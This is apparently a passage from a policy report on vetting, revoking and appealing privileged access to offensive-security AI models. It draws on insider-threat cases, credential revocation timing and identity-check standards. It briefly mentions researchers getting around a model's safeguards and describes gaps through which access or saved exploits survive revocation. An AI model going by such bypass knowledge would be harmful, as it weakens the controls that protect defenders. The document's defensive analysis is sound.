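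A panel of behavioural experts later read Ivins's psychiatric records with a court's permission. It concluded that he already had a long history of mental illness when he joined the laboratory, and that this would have disqualified him from a Secret clearance if the Army had known. Officials could have obtained the medical records that contained this information. In 2000, Ivins told a counsellor about a plan to poison a young woman, and emailed a former colleague that he sometimes had paranoid, delusional thoughts. Laboratory entry records showed that he worked unusual hours alone at night shortly before the letters went out.

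If the FBI was right, Ivins, unlike Williams, posed some danger from the beginning, and it got worse. The yearly medical and psychological reviews that the US government requires of people who work with nuclear weapons might have uncovered it. An ordinary search of criminal and credit records probably would not have, because those records don't show psychiatric treatment.

The panel knew whom the FBI blamed before it opened the file. Scientists often work late, so the night hours became suspicious only once investigators knew when the letters had been posted. A threat or a plan to harm somebody is a much better reason to act than a diagnosis, because most people with a psychiatric illness never hurt anyone, and some would avoid treatment or hide it if it could end their access.

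### Jack Teixeira

Jack Teixeira maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He had a Top Secret clearance because his job gave him access to networks that carried secret reports. In 2022, he began sharing those reports with people he knew on Discord, a chat service. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, when he was 21. In November 2024, a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

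His superiors had noticed his conduct months before the arrest, but he kept his access throughout. According to internal memos that prosecutors filed in court, staff saw him taking notes on intelligence in September 2022 and told him to stop. In October, he asked detailed questions at an intelligence briefing, and a supervisor again told him to keep to his own work. In January 2023, a sergeant saw him viewing intelligence unrelated to his job.

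The Air Force's inspector general reported in December 2023 that a few members of the unit knew most of this and deliberately withheld the full details, partly because they feared security officials would overreact. If any of them had reported it fully, the leaks would probably have ended months earlier. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

Earlier, in 2018, Teixeira's school had suspended him over remarks about weapons, and the police had then refused him a firearms permit. A check could find these facts, but they were weak evidence of whether he would leak documents. His superiors had much better evidence, because he repeatedly read material he didn't need after they had told him not to.

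Prosecutors described Teixeira as a young man who wanted to impress his friends, not as someone who had changed sides. His case is the clearest of the four examples of a poor organisational response. It also shows a weakness in asking whether someone's job "needs" access. Teixeira needed access to maintain the network, but he did not need to read what was on it. An AI workspace administrator whose job is to add and remove users may be in a similar position. A request from that person's account for a working exploit is worth questioning, even though the same request from a tester would not be.

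### What each check could have revealed

The table applies five kinds of check to the four cases. "Monitoring of use" means watching how the person used the access they had, whether to a network, a laboratory or a client's secrets.

| Case | Identity check | Renewal | Record check | Colleagues' reports | Monitoring of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Williams | Nothing | Nothing, since his job and need were genuine | Perhaps unexplained income | Perhaps his spending, but he led the leak inquiry | Copying of components, if someone independent reviewed it |
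| Goldberg, Martin and Martino | Nothing | Nothing, since their jobs were genuine | Probably nothing before the attacks | Little, since two of them were colleagues | Work on non-clients' systems, if they used company accounts; not Martino's tips to the gang |
| Bruce Ivins | Nothing | Nothing from a form; perhaps a lot from a medical review | Little in criminal or credit records; a lot in psychiatric records | His account of paranoid thoughts | Unusual hours alone at night |
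| Jack Teixeira | Nothing | Perhaps that he didn't need to read the reports | A school suspension and a refused permit | Repeated breaches of instructions | Reading unrelated to his job |

An identity check would have revealed nothing in any of the four cases, because none of these people pretended to be someone else. Renewal does little better unless the reviewer asks what the person has actually been doing. (The Akhter brothers are a useful contrast, because a simple search of their names would have found their convictions.)

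Monitoring of use could have found something in every case, but the table makes it look more effective than it would have been. The right night or file is easy to pick out once the crime is known, but a reviewer beforehand would have seen the same signs among thousands of innocent ones and faced many false alarms. Four famous cases also can't show how often each check works, because a case in which a colleague's report prevented the harm would probably never become famous.

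### Resentment and support

Closer scrutiny could itself drive people to do harm. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the defence company Northrop, was in debt after his marriage failed in 1984. His five-year reinvestigation was approaching, and he feared that investigators would find the debts and he would lose his clearance and job. Herbig and Wiskoff report that he tried to solve the problem by offering stealth-aircraft secrets to the Soviet Union. The FBI intercepted him, and he received two life sentences.

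Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer whose company dismissed him for spying on executives' messages. Several years later, he hacked the company and said he did it because security staff had humiliated him when they removed him. He and Cavanagh both had an interest in blaming their circumstances, and Cavanagh would have had debts even without a reinvestigation. Still, both accounts are believable, and treating people decently during a check or a dismissal takes very little effort.

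The objection is strongest against inquiries into private life. Many security testers would resent having to tell an AI company about a divorce or a loan, and those with something to hide would lie. Testers have less reason to object to monitoring that applies to everyone, covers only their use of the model and follows rules they know in advance. Employers can also reduce the fear that drove Cavanagh by explaining that debt disclosed early will not by itself end someone's access.

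The evidence that supportive responses prevent betrayal is fairly weak. Clinicians who interviewed convicted spies speculated that timely help might have prevented some of the crimes, but they had no comparison group of people who received help. Employee assistance programmes, which offer staff counselling and similar services, have struggled because government employees don't trust promises of confidentiality.

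Support can also fail if the person keeps the access. Jeffrey Carney, an Air Force sergeant in Berlin, was deeply unhappy and asked his supervisors to take away his clearance. He would have been hard to replace, so they recommended counselling and left his access in place. The counselling did not help, and he began visiting East German agents, who were careful to seem kind. He supplied them with secrets for years.

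Carney needed both help and a break from the access. A company could let anyone with privileged AI access hand it back for a few months, without giving a reason, and regain it through a short check. Some people would use this option only if both the employer and the provider promised not to hold it against them. A voluntary break would do nothing about someone like Williams, who did not want to stop.

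Colleagues are more likely to speak up if they know what to report and what will happen next. In a US opinion poll that Herbig describes, respondents were evenly split between immediately reporting a co-worker's security violation and first urging the person to stop. In later discussion groups, people said they would report behaviour that was serious and clearly connected to security. PERSEREC's researchers responded with a short list of specific acts to report, such as keeping classified material at home.

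An equivalent list for offensive AI might include lending a login, testing a system without permission, and moving exploits to a personal device. It should not include "seems unhappy". The company should also explain that a report will lead first to a conversation, unless there are signs of an attack in progress. Teixeira's colleagues kept quiet partly because they expected a much harsher response.

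## Revocation: what it stops and what it cannot undo

An employer or provider can respond to a worrying report about someone by narrowing their access, suspending it, revoking it or banning them, in increasing order of severity. If a permanent ban were the only response, colleagues would often be right to keep quiet.

| Action | What the person keeps | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | The grant, with fewer models, projects or kinds of work | The job has shrunk, or only one kind of use is in doubt |
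| Suspension | The grant, which they cannot use until someone settles a question | A serious suspicion that nobody has yet confirmed |
| Revocation | The provider's ordinary service, and usually the right to apply again | The reason for access has gone, or the holder broke the rules |
| Ban | Perhaps nothing, since the provider refuses new applications and may close the ordinary account too | Confirmed, deliberate misuse |

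OpenAI's customers can narrow access themselves. A workspace owner can remove a tester's access to the specialised Cyber models by turning off Daybreak Red for that person and leaving Blue on. The owner should check what Blue still allows, because in a company approved for Red, GPT-6 Astra refuses less even for people who have only Blue. Blue holders elsewhere get that model with its standard safeguards.

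Individuals who lose Daybreak approval keep their ChatGPT accounts and existing chats, and they can still use OpenAI's ordinary models.

A ban works only if the provider can recognise the person when they come back. If an employer did the vetting, the provider may have only a work email address, which will change when the person changes jobs. A provider that wants to enforce bans has to verify users' identities in advance, because a banned user has no reason to send in a passport.

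### The layers that must all close

None of these decisions takes effect until someone has closed every route the person can use, and a tester at an approved company may have five.

When one tester leaves, the company should remove that person's role or project assignment and keep the grant for everyone else. If the whole company loses approval, the provider ends the grant.

**API keys.** Customers delete API keys in a separate dashboard, according to OpenAI's security advice. An owner could switch Daybreak off for the whole project, but that would also cut off colleagues' programs. Deleting one key is much less disruptive if the company has given each program its own, and OpenAI can then show each key's usage. OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* describes a permanent record of administrative activity, including the lifecycle of each key. An administrator could use this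 record to find keys the tester created, but not a colleague's key that the tester had copied.

Stricter rules adopted after a scare may not apply to existing keys. At the French AI company Mistral, a new limit on how long keys last applies only to keys created afterwards, according to its *API key expiration policy*. Older keys keep working, even those with no end date.

Disabling a person's login prevents new sign-ins, but a browser or coding tool that is already signed in may keep working for a while.

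**Linked cloud accounts.** Companies can also reach Daybreak models through Amazon Bedrock. OpenAI still has to approve these companies, but their staff use Amazon accounts, so an administrator who removes a role in ChatGPT should also check the permissions at Amazon. According to Anthropic's application instructions, some of its customers similarly connect their approval to a Microsoft Azure account, and others to another company's coding tool.

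Cutting off an agent's access to the model stops it from planning anything new, but it doesn't stop ordinary programs the agent has already started on the company's computers, such as a scan that repeats every night. Someone has to find those and shut them down separately.

### How long access survives

The time for which someone keeps access they should have lost is a sum of four parts:

exposure = time to learn of the change + time to decide + time for settings to spread + remaining life of any session or key

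OpenAI tells customers to allow about 10 minutes for workspace changes to take effect and up to 15 for API projects. It gives the 10-minute figure for switching access on and correcting mistakes, so an administrator who needs to remove someone quickly should check that the removal has worked. For keys, the example below uses Anthropic's seven-day limit in Defense Access and assumes that nobody cancels the key separately.

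A tester leaves at 5 p.m. on Friday. The administrator hears about it at 9 a.m. on Monday, takes two hours to confirm it and removes the tester's roles at 11 a.m. The change takes 15 minutes to spread, and just before it does, the tester creates a new key that lasts seven days. The total is:

64 hours + 2 hours + 0.25 hours + 168 hours = 234.25 hours, or about 9.8 days

This is the worst case. A key created on Friday afternoon would expire the following Friday, seven days after the tester left. The next table changes one or two parts of the example at a time.

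| What the company does | Learn | Decide | Spread | Key | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hears on Monday and forgets the key | 64 h | 2 h | 15 min | 168 h | 9.8 days |
| Hears on Monday and cancels the key | 64 h | 2 h | 15 min | 0 | 2.8 days |
| Hears at once but forgets the key | 0 | 2 h | 15 min | 168 h | 7.1 days |
| Hears at once and cancels the key | 0 | 2 h | 15 min | 0 | 2 h 15 min |
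| Decides beforehand and finishes by 5 p.m. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

The settings delay makes up about 0.1% of the total in the first row, so faster software would hardly help that company. It would gain far more from prompt notice from the personnel department and a list of keys. Minutes do matter in a hostile dismissal, however. Muneeb Akhter began destroying data six minutes after Opexus dismissed him.

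A company can measure its exposure before an incident by comparing when each person who left in the past year departed with when their last key, role or session stopped working. The longest gaps will probably matter more than the average, because a single forgotten key can leave access open even if every other removal was prompt.

A company can also make a copied key useless outside its own network. OpenAI lets customers reject API requests from network addresses they have not listed. The restriction doesn't cover people signing in through a browser or app. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a list for the whole organisation has no effect on a project with its own active list. The company also has to close the tester's remote connection to its network, because requests sent through that connection would come from an approved address.

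### Carrying "session revoked" between companies

Live sessions are hard to close because the employer checks the login, but the AI provider then issues the token, a temporary pass that lets the person keep working without signing in again. API Evangelist, a site about software interfaces, gives the example of a user who is fired 40 minutes after receiving a one-hour token. The token would work for another 20 minutes because the usual sign-in standards include no way to notify the company that accepted it.

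The OpenID Foundation, which publishes sign-in standards, finished two specifications in September 2025 that address this gap. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) sets out a channel through which companies send each other security messages. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the messages, including "session revoked".

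The sender is called the transmitter and the recipient the receiver. If an employer's identity service were the transmitter and an AI provider the receiver, the process would go like this:

1. The provider reads the identity service's published settings, which include where to find the keys for checking its signatures.
2. The provider asks for a stream of messages and lists the kinds it can act on. The identity service replies with the kinds it will send.
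3. The employer ends a tester's session, and the identity service sends a "session revoked" message that identifies the sender, the intended recipient and the session. It can add the time, who or what started the revocation, and separate explanations for administrators and for the user.
4. The provider checks that the message came from the right sender, finds the matching sessions and responds.

The message can identify one session, or it can combine details such as a user, a device and a customer account to cover every session that matches all of them. An employer could therefore end a tester's sessions on a stolen laptop without ending those on the tester's office computer.

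The transmitter must warn the receiver before pausing or disabling the stream. If it gives a time for a revocation, that must be when the revocation happened. The receiver must check the transmitter's identity. It must also discard any message containing a detail that the transmitter marked as critical but the receiver can't process, since it might otherwise act against the wrong person.

However, the receiver does not have to end the session. Tulshibagwale and colleagues let each pair of companies decide whether a message is information or an instruction that the receiver must enforce. A company that relies on these messages for offensive AI should therefore contractually require the provider to end matching sessions within a stated number of minutes.

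The framework partly solves the problem of a link that breaks unnoticed. A receiver that has received nothing for a while can request a test message. If it arrives, the channel works. The test does not prove that the employer's personnel department is reporting departures through the channel, so the company should occasionally close a dummy account and check whether the receiver is notified.

*CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) proposes minimum requirements that would make products from different vendors more likely to work together. It requires signed messages and a stated reason for each revoked session. But the July draft lets a product qualify by supporting any one of three uses: ended sessions, changed credentials or changes in whether a device meets security rules. A buyer of a conforming product would still have to ask whether it handles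 ended sessions.

CAEP has a separate message for a changed or revoked credential, but its list of credentials, which includes passwords, certificates and physical security keys, does not include API keys. Two companies can agree to add them. Agents are easier to cover, because the specification includes "robotic users" as well as human ones. However, a message about a tester's sessions would not necessarily stop an agent with its own identity, so the employer might need to send a second message about the agent.

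Messages could also go from the AI provider to the employer. CAEP defines a message for reporting a change in how risky a user appears, on a scale of low, medium and high. A provider that saw strange activity on a tester's account could alert the employer, who is better placed to find out whether the tester is working on an unusual project or has lost a laptop.

Apple, IBM and Okta are among the companies that have adopted the standards, according to the OpenID Foundation. SailPoint's *Shared Signals Framework (SSF)* describes a product that automatically sends "session revoked" messages when a person's employment status meets certain conditions, which is the link needed to end access when someone leaves a company. OpenAI's onboarding guide for companies does not mention Shared Signals.

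### Acting before giving notice

An employer who dismisses someone knows that their access should end. Suspected misuse is a harder case because the holder may be innocent. Warning holders before revoking access lets them explain, but it also gives guilty ones time to copy exploits or delete records.

The choice depends on three quantities. Let p be the probability that the holder is misusing access, H the harm a guilty holder would do after a warning, and C the cost to an innocent holder of a sudden suspension. Suspending first prevents pH of harm on average and imposes (1 − p)C of cost on average. It is worthwhile when pH is larger than (1 − p)C, which means:

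p > C / (C + H)

If a guilty holder could do $200,000 of harm and an innocent one would lose $2,000 of work, the provider should suspend first whenever the chance of misuse is above about 1%. If the holder is defending a hospital from an attack and suspension would cost $50,000, the threshold rises to 20%. An alert with a 3.8% chance of being right, as in the earlier base-rate example, would justify suspending the first holder but not the second.

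These figures are invented, and real ones would be rough. C is also easy to underestimate. A suspended tester may lose a client's trust or a promotion, and colleagues may remember the suspicion but forget that it was wrong. A provider can also cut off people whom nobody suspects of anything, as OpenAI did when it mistakenly removed some Daybreak Blue accounts.

A provider can reduce the harm from a mistaken suspension without warning a guilty holder in advance. It can suspend only the privileged access and leave the holder the ordinary model, let the employer move urgent work to an approved colleague, and contact the holder as soon as the suspension takes effect. It should also set a deadline for deciding the case, so that a suspension meant to last a day doesn't become permanent.

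When a lapse suggests no bad intent, a warning should come before revocation. A holder whose professional certificate has expired, for example, should get a warning and a deadline, because a few more days of access add little risk.

Whoever revokes access over suspected misuse should save the records before deleting keys and accounts. Investigators will need to know which keys the suspect used, what they asked for and where the results went.

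### What revocation cannot recall

Revoking a person's access to a model leaves them with any output they saved. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Cyber on turning known flaws into working exploits. In another test, the model had to write the most damaging demonstration exploits it could for an open-source program, along with a technical explanation. Someone who saved this kind of output could use it without the model and, in many cases, without the skill to write such code.

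Someone who loses an individual Daybreak approval could presumably still reopen an old chat and copy an exploit from it, because OpenAI leaves existing chats in place. OpenAI could lock those chats, but this would stop only people careless enough not to have saved a copy, and honest researchers may need the chats to finish reporting a flaw. Chats in a company workspace are easier to deal with, since the company can close the person's access to the whole workspace.

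Prompt revocation also affects only a small part of what a long-standing holder could have collected. For a tester with two years of access, the 9.8 days in the worst case above are about 1.3% of the total. Removing the tester at once would stop them from using the model against the company in anger, which is the danger in a hostile dismissal, but it would do almost nothing about a collection they had been building since the first month.

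Fixing the flaw an exploit uses is the closest a company can come to recalling the exploit. When a company removes someone it distrusts, it should list the unfixed flaws that person worked on, repair its own systems and press other vendors to fix theirs quickly. This requires a log, kept as the work happens, of which flaws each person studied, what exploits they produced and where they stored them. Without one, the company would have to assume the former employee knew about every unfixed flaw. The log would be valuable to an attacker, so few people should be able to read it.

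Limits set in advance reduce how much there is to recall. A tester who can produce 20 exploits a day could make almost 200 in 9.8 days, while a cap of three a day would hold the number to about 29. A cap might annoy a team with a large legitimate project, but its manager could ask for a temporary increase and give a reason. Companies can also require testers to run the model on machines from which they can't copy files. Someone could still photograph the screen, but taking a large collection that way would be slow and conspicuous.

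Revoking access does not remove what a person has already learned. A tester who has watched a model find hundreds of flaws may recognise similar ones unaided. This is a reason to expect only modest results from revocation, since a banned expert keeps their skills and may have another model to use. It is a weaker reason to restrict access in the first place, because security courses and ordinary jobs also teach people to attack systems, and defenders need the same skills.

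### The withdrawal of June 2026

The largest withdrawal of access so far resulted from a government order, not misuse by a holder. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, it received a US government directive to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

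Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Its other models stayed available. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day (Anthropic, 2026; Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Versions sold through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds had to be switched on separately.

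In terms of the exposure sum, the withdrawal was very fast because nobody had to work out whom to remove. But it also harmed people the order did not cover. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives wrote to the government that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". These executives were customers with an interest in getting the models back, and their letter did not measure how many flaws went unfixed. Still, US citizens defending US systems lost a tool the order allowed them to use.

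Better records could have spared some of them. Mythos 5 had few users, all in organisations that Anthropic knew. Anthropic could have switched the model off for everyone that evening, then restored it to each organisation once an officer there had listed the eligible staff and blocked everyone else. Employers usually know their staff's nationality or can ask. Restoring access this way might have taken days instead of two weeks, if the government had accepted employers' lists as proof.

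Relying on identity documents would have been harder. Many driving licences, unlike passports, do not show nationality, and some people are citizens of two countries. Staff who get access through an employer may never have shown Anthropic a document.

Even good records of this kind would have been a poor solution for Fable 5. Anthropic said the model was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and collecting all their nationalities would be a serious intrusion to comply with an order that lasted 18 days. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* nevertheless advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on nationality. Such controls would make the next order less disruptive for US citizens, but they might also make a government more willing to issue one, and they would split security teams that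 depend on foreign colleagues. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, warned in Bloomberg Government's report that a blunt restriction could push people towards less transparent workarounds.

Restricting what the model would do would have fitted the problem better than restricting who could use it. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one exploit in the researchers' report. It then trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model, but it also interrupts more harmless coding work. The filter narrows what the model will do for one kind of request and leaves everyone's access in place. Anthropic could not have relied on the filter alone on 12 June,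 because it did not yet exist and the directive was about users' nationality.

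## Mistaken removal, appeals and privacy

More than a hundred executives wrote to the government when the June 2026 order cut off every user of Anthropic's two newest models. But when a provider wrongly removes one independent researcher, that researcher may be the only person who complains, and the provider's support staff may have no power to correct the mistake.

### What a wrongful removal costs

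Holders who lose privileged access usually keep the ordinary model, so the harm from a mistaken removal depends on how much of their work that model refuses. A code reviewer may be little affected, but someone halfway through confirming a flaw in a hospital's software may have to stop, leaving the hospital exposed for longer. Bug bounty programmes generally pay only the first person to report a flaw, so an independent researcher who loses access for two weeks can lose the whole payment.

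The damage to a tester's reputation can continue after access is restored. A client who hears that an AI company has cut off a tester will probably suspect misuse before a software fault, and a carelessly run shared register could spread that suspicion to other providers. A provider can easily limit this harm by stating in the removal notice, if true, that it does not suspect misuse.

Refusals can also make people afraid to do legitimate work. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user who had failed to get access said they paid £90 a month and were checking their own code. They now worried that OpenAI would ban their account if they asked ChatGPT anything about security.

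### OpenAI's error and the forum reports

In the best-documented mistake, a verification fault led OpenAI to remove some individuals' Daybreak Blue access. The company apologised and said the error was its own. But it reviews their new applications under its current requirements and doesn't promise to restore their access. OpenAI doesn't say how many people lost access or what the fault was, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them should have failed the original check.

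If OpenAI could no longer rely on those checks, it had good reason to repeat them. But it could have given holders a week or two to verify again before cutting them off, at least where their use looked normal. Any impostors among them would also have kept access during that time, so the choice depends on how likely it is that the fault let impostors in.

The person who started the forum thread said OpenAI removed their Daybreak access (under the programme's older name) on 7 July 2026 because their paid plan had lapsed. They bought an eligible plan, but re-verification with the same identity documents failed several times. OpenAI's email had told them to contact support if they thought there was an error, but support replied that it could neither override the result nor give details.

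Others in the thread said they had also lost access around a change of plan, and several had moved to Claude. These individual reports can't show how often re-verification fails, because people who regained access easily had no reason to post. OpenAI may also have had a valid reason to refuse some of those who did post. The original removal followed OpenAI's rules, but a lapsed subscription isn't evidence of whether someone is trustworthy. OpenAI could pause access when a plan lapses and restore it when the holder pays again, unless something else has changed.

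### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer

If holders lose access because of their plan or security settings, OpenAI tells them which requirement they no longer meet. It gives no details of the checks behind a failed verification. People can try again if the website allows it, but OpenAI's staff have given conflicting advice. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a support employee wrote that the programme allowed neither retries nor appeals, while the researcher's screen showed a prompt to retry.

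Anthropic keeps "sole discretion" over withdrawing access for policy violations. Refused applicants can reapply after seven days, but the programme guide doesn't specify whether people removed for misuse can too. The guide also contains no commitment to give reasons for removal and no description of how to appeal it. Anthropic does have an appeal form for people whose whole account it has banned, and a help form for people who run out of attempts at the identity check. The remedy is therefore less clearly described for people who lose only privileged access than for those who lose their whole account.

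### What a clearance holder receives

The US government promises much more to people it considers too unreliable to hold a security clearance. Executive Order 12968, a 1995 order that The American Presidency Project reproduces, sets out these steps:

1. The agency explains its decision in writing, in as much detail as national security allows.
2. On request, it provides the documents behind the decision within 30 days, subject to the usual disclosure laws.
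3. The person may hire a lawyer, reply in writing and ask for a review.
4. The agency gives written reasons for the result of the review.
5. The person may appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field.
6. At some point, the person may appear before a decision-maker who did not investigate the case.

An agency head can withhold a step in the appeal process by certifying that it would reveal classified information and damage national security. The order also allows no appeal of a decision that someone no longer *needs* access. AI providers could make the same distinction. A tester who moves to sales doesn't need a hearing before losing access, but one accused of attacking a hospital should have a chance to respond.

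Courts rarely second-guess security clearance decisions. Thomas Egan, a labourer at a US Navy submarine base, lost his job in 1983 after the Navy denied him a clearance over criminal convictions and past drinking problems. He had replied to the Navy's reasons and appealed, but the Navy dismissed him before its appeals board ruled. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board hearing federal employees' job appeals could not review the merits of the clearance decision. The Court said that nobody has a right to a clearance and that officials should err towards denial. It also called clearance decisions "an inexact science at best", which is a good reason to let people correct the facts.

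Lower courts still apply the rule. In April 2026, a federal appeals court rejected a disabled job applicant's claim that officials had delayed his clearance to punish him for complaining about discrimination, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026).

Courts' power to review the *process* of revoking a clearance is in dispute. Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents government whistleblowers, had held a clearance for more than two decades when the Trump administration revoked it in 2025 without the usual procedure. He lost access even to some documents he had filed for his own clients. In *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), a judge of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that courts may not decide who is trustworthy but may decide whether the government used lawful means, and sided with Zaid at a preliminary stage. The government appealed. In May 2026, its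 lawyer argued that courts could not review a revocation even if it was based on the person's race or refusal to pay a bribe, according to Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al*.

| Decision | Reasons | Way to object | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI refuses an individual's verification | No details of the checks | Contact support; try again if the site allows it | Not support staff |
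| Anthropic withdraws programme access | None promised in the guide | None described in the guide | Not stated |
| Anthropic bans an account | None promised in its help article | Appeal form | Its Safeguards team investigates |
| A US agency revokes a clearance as unreliable | Written, with limits for secrecy | Reply, personal appearance and appeal | The appeal panel or the agency head |

### Whether a company owes the same

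A private company has a reasonable case for offering less than the government does. The US Constitution limits what officials can do to citizens, but a company can usually choose its customers. People who lose Daybreak can apply to Anthropic, as some in the forum thread did, whereas someone who loses a clearance has no other government to apply to. Three-person panels would also be slow and expensive for a programme with thousands of individual members, and the cost might lead a provider to admit fewer people.

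That case is weaker when only two or three companies offer the capability and a person's income depends on it. It is even weaker when the provider made the mistake or invited people to spend money on qualifying. The US government reviews applications for Anthropic's highest tier with the company, so some of those decisions are not purely private. The government also adopted its clearance procedure even though the executive order expressly creates no right to it, and a company could do the same.

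European law may already require providers to offer an appeal for some automated removals. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where it allows them under a contract or with consent, the person can ask a human to intervene and can contest the result. Losing a tool needed for work might count as a serious enough effect, though a provider could argue that the ordinary model is an adequate substitute.

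A sensible rule would vary the process with the accusation. A first-time applicant with an unreadable document needs a clear message and another way to prove who they are. An existing holder accused of deliberate misuse needs to know roughly what the accusation is and to have a reviewer who did not make the first decision, but neither person needs a court-style hearing.

### Whether reasons help people evade checks

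Providers have a good security reason to keep some details secret. Someone using a stolen identity could submit several dates of birth and learn from the error messages which one was right. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* therefore tells identity-checking services to prevent failed applicants from working out which of their details matched official records. Similarly, a provider that reveals exactly which request caused a misuse alert helps a dishonest holder word the next request to avoid detection.

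But most useful reasons reveal nothing of this kind. "We can't read this type of document" does not help a thief who holds a stolen passport, and a holder who reads "your plan has lapsed" learns only what they could see on their bill. Even when a provider suspects misuse, it could say that it is concerned about testing without permission during a particular week, and ask for the contract. The holder can answer that without learning how the detection system works. A dishonest holder would learn that the provider had noticed something, but they would already know that from the suspension.

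Withholding all reasons also harms security. Honest people guess at what went wrong and waste attempts, and support staff then have to deal with repeated attempts that may look like fraud. One forum member claimed, without giving evidence, that OpenAI automatically rejects new accounts. The researcher in the other thread guessed that the problem came from applying on the organisation form by mistake.

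### Who is most likely to lose access by mistake

Independent researchers have the fewest alternatives when an identity check fails. If it happens to an employee at a large company, a colleague can finish the security test and the company can call its account manager at the AI provider. Someone working alone has neither option and, in OpenAI's case, must rely on support staff who cannot change the result.

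A second group has valid documents that the system does not accept or cannot read. A Russian citizen who was born in Estonia and has always lived there wrote on OpenAI's forum that the identity check repeatedly failed to read their Estonian residence permit, even though they tried different lighting, angles and backgrounds. They had already bought a €94 security key to qualify. Nothing in the post shows that OpenAI rejected them because of their nationality, but a check built around passports and national identity cards can disadvantage foreign residents even without a rule against them.

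NIST's limits allow document-checking software to reject up to one genuine document in ten. If 2,000 honest holders must all verify again, 200 could fail on the first attempt. If the failures were random, more attempts would help, since only about 20 holders would fail twice and two would fail three times. But if 20 of the holders have a document the software can't read, all 20 will fail however often they try.

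For the second kind, NIST recommends using trusted referees (trained staff who can help someone without the usual documents) and accepting people who vouch for an applicant. A provider could let a known open-source project or a former client vouch for a researcher. Fraudsters could recruit people to vouch falsely, so the provider would have to check whoever vouches too. It could limit this extra work to applicants who had failed the standard check.

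Explicit nationality rules cause a harder problem, which a better photograph can't solve. The executive order limits eligibility for clearances to US citizens, with narrow exceptions, and resolves any doubt in favour of national security. That standard would suit AI access badly, because many companies' defenders are foreign nationals, and Daybreak and the Cyber Verification Program serve customers outside the United States. OpenAI restricts Daybreak by region and says it can't approve people where the programme is unavailable, however good their record.

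### The privacy cost of checking again

Each new identity check can create another copy of someone's passport and another scan of their face. Anthropic's revised privacy policy for individual plans took effect on 8 July 2026. It covers document scans, photos or videos of the user and "facial geometry templates", according to Techzine. A template is a set of measurements that software takes from a selfie and compares with the photograph on the document. The policy applies to a researcher with Defense Access on a Pro plan but not to a colleague on an Enterprise plan, because it excludes business plans.

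Anthropic says that Persona, the outside identity-checking firm, holds the images, and that Anthropic does not use them to train models. Anthropic's staff can look at the records when they review an appeal. ID Tech's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* points out that Anthropic's help article gives no specific deadline for Persona to delete them. This matters because people can't change their face if the images are stolen, as they could change a password. Some users object to Persona itself. Discord chose the firm for age checks in February 2026 and reversed the decision after complaints, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*.

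Each additional face check also adds a chance of error. NIST allows software to wrongly reject a genuine face once in 100 comparisons, and requires that results for any sex, age or skin-tone group be no more than 25% worse than the overall rate. The table shows the chance that an honest holder fails at least once in five years, assuming errors are independent between checks.

| Frequency of face checks | At the overall limit (1% errors) | In the worst-served group allowed (1.25%) |
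|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 4.9% | 6.1% |
| Once a month | 45% | 53% |

Monthly face checks would therefore wrongly reject almost half of honest holders at some point, and would not reveal whether anyone had changed jobs. A provider should repeat the face check only when it doubts who is using the account, for example after a takeover or when it suspects the holder has lent the account to someone else. For routine renewals, a sign-in with the registered security key and a question about the holder's current work would collect far less personal data.

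NIST requires identity services to get explicit consent for face data, publish how long they keep it and explain how people can have it deleted. It also provides for alternatives to automated face matching, such as sending a code to a confirmed postal address or phone number. A code is weaker evidence than a face match, because a relative at the same address could open the letter. Deleting an image also prevents a reviewer from re-examining it. A provider could keep the images until the appeal deadline has passed, then delete them and keep only the date and result.

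### Safeguards that cost little security

The cheapest improvement is to let the provider's staff correct automated mistakes. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require identity services to have human staff who can override automated decisions about complaints. The services must also review the evidence impartially, let people track their complaints and put the instructions on a public website. NIST wrote these rules for government services, so they do not bind OpenAI or Anthropic. Impostors could deceive or bribe the staff who can override decisions, and NIST requires controls against fraud in the complaints process. A provider could withhold this power from ordinary support staff and have a second person approve each reversal.

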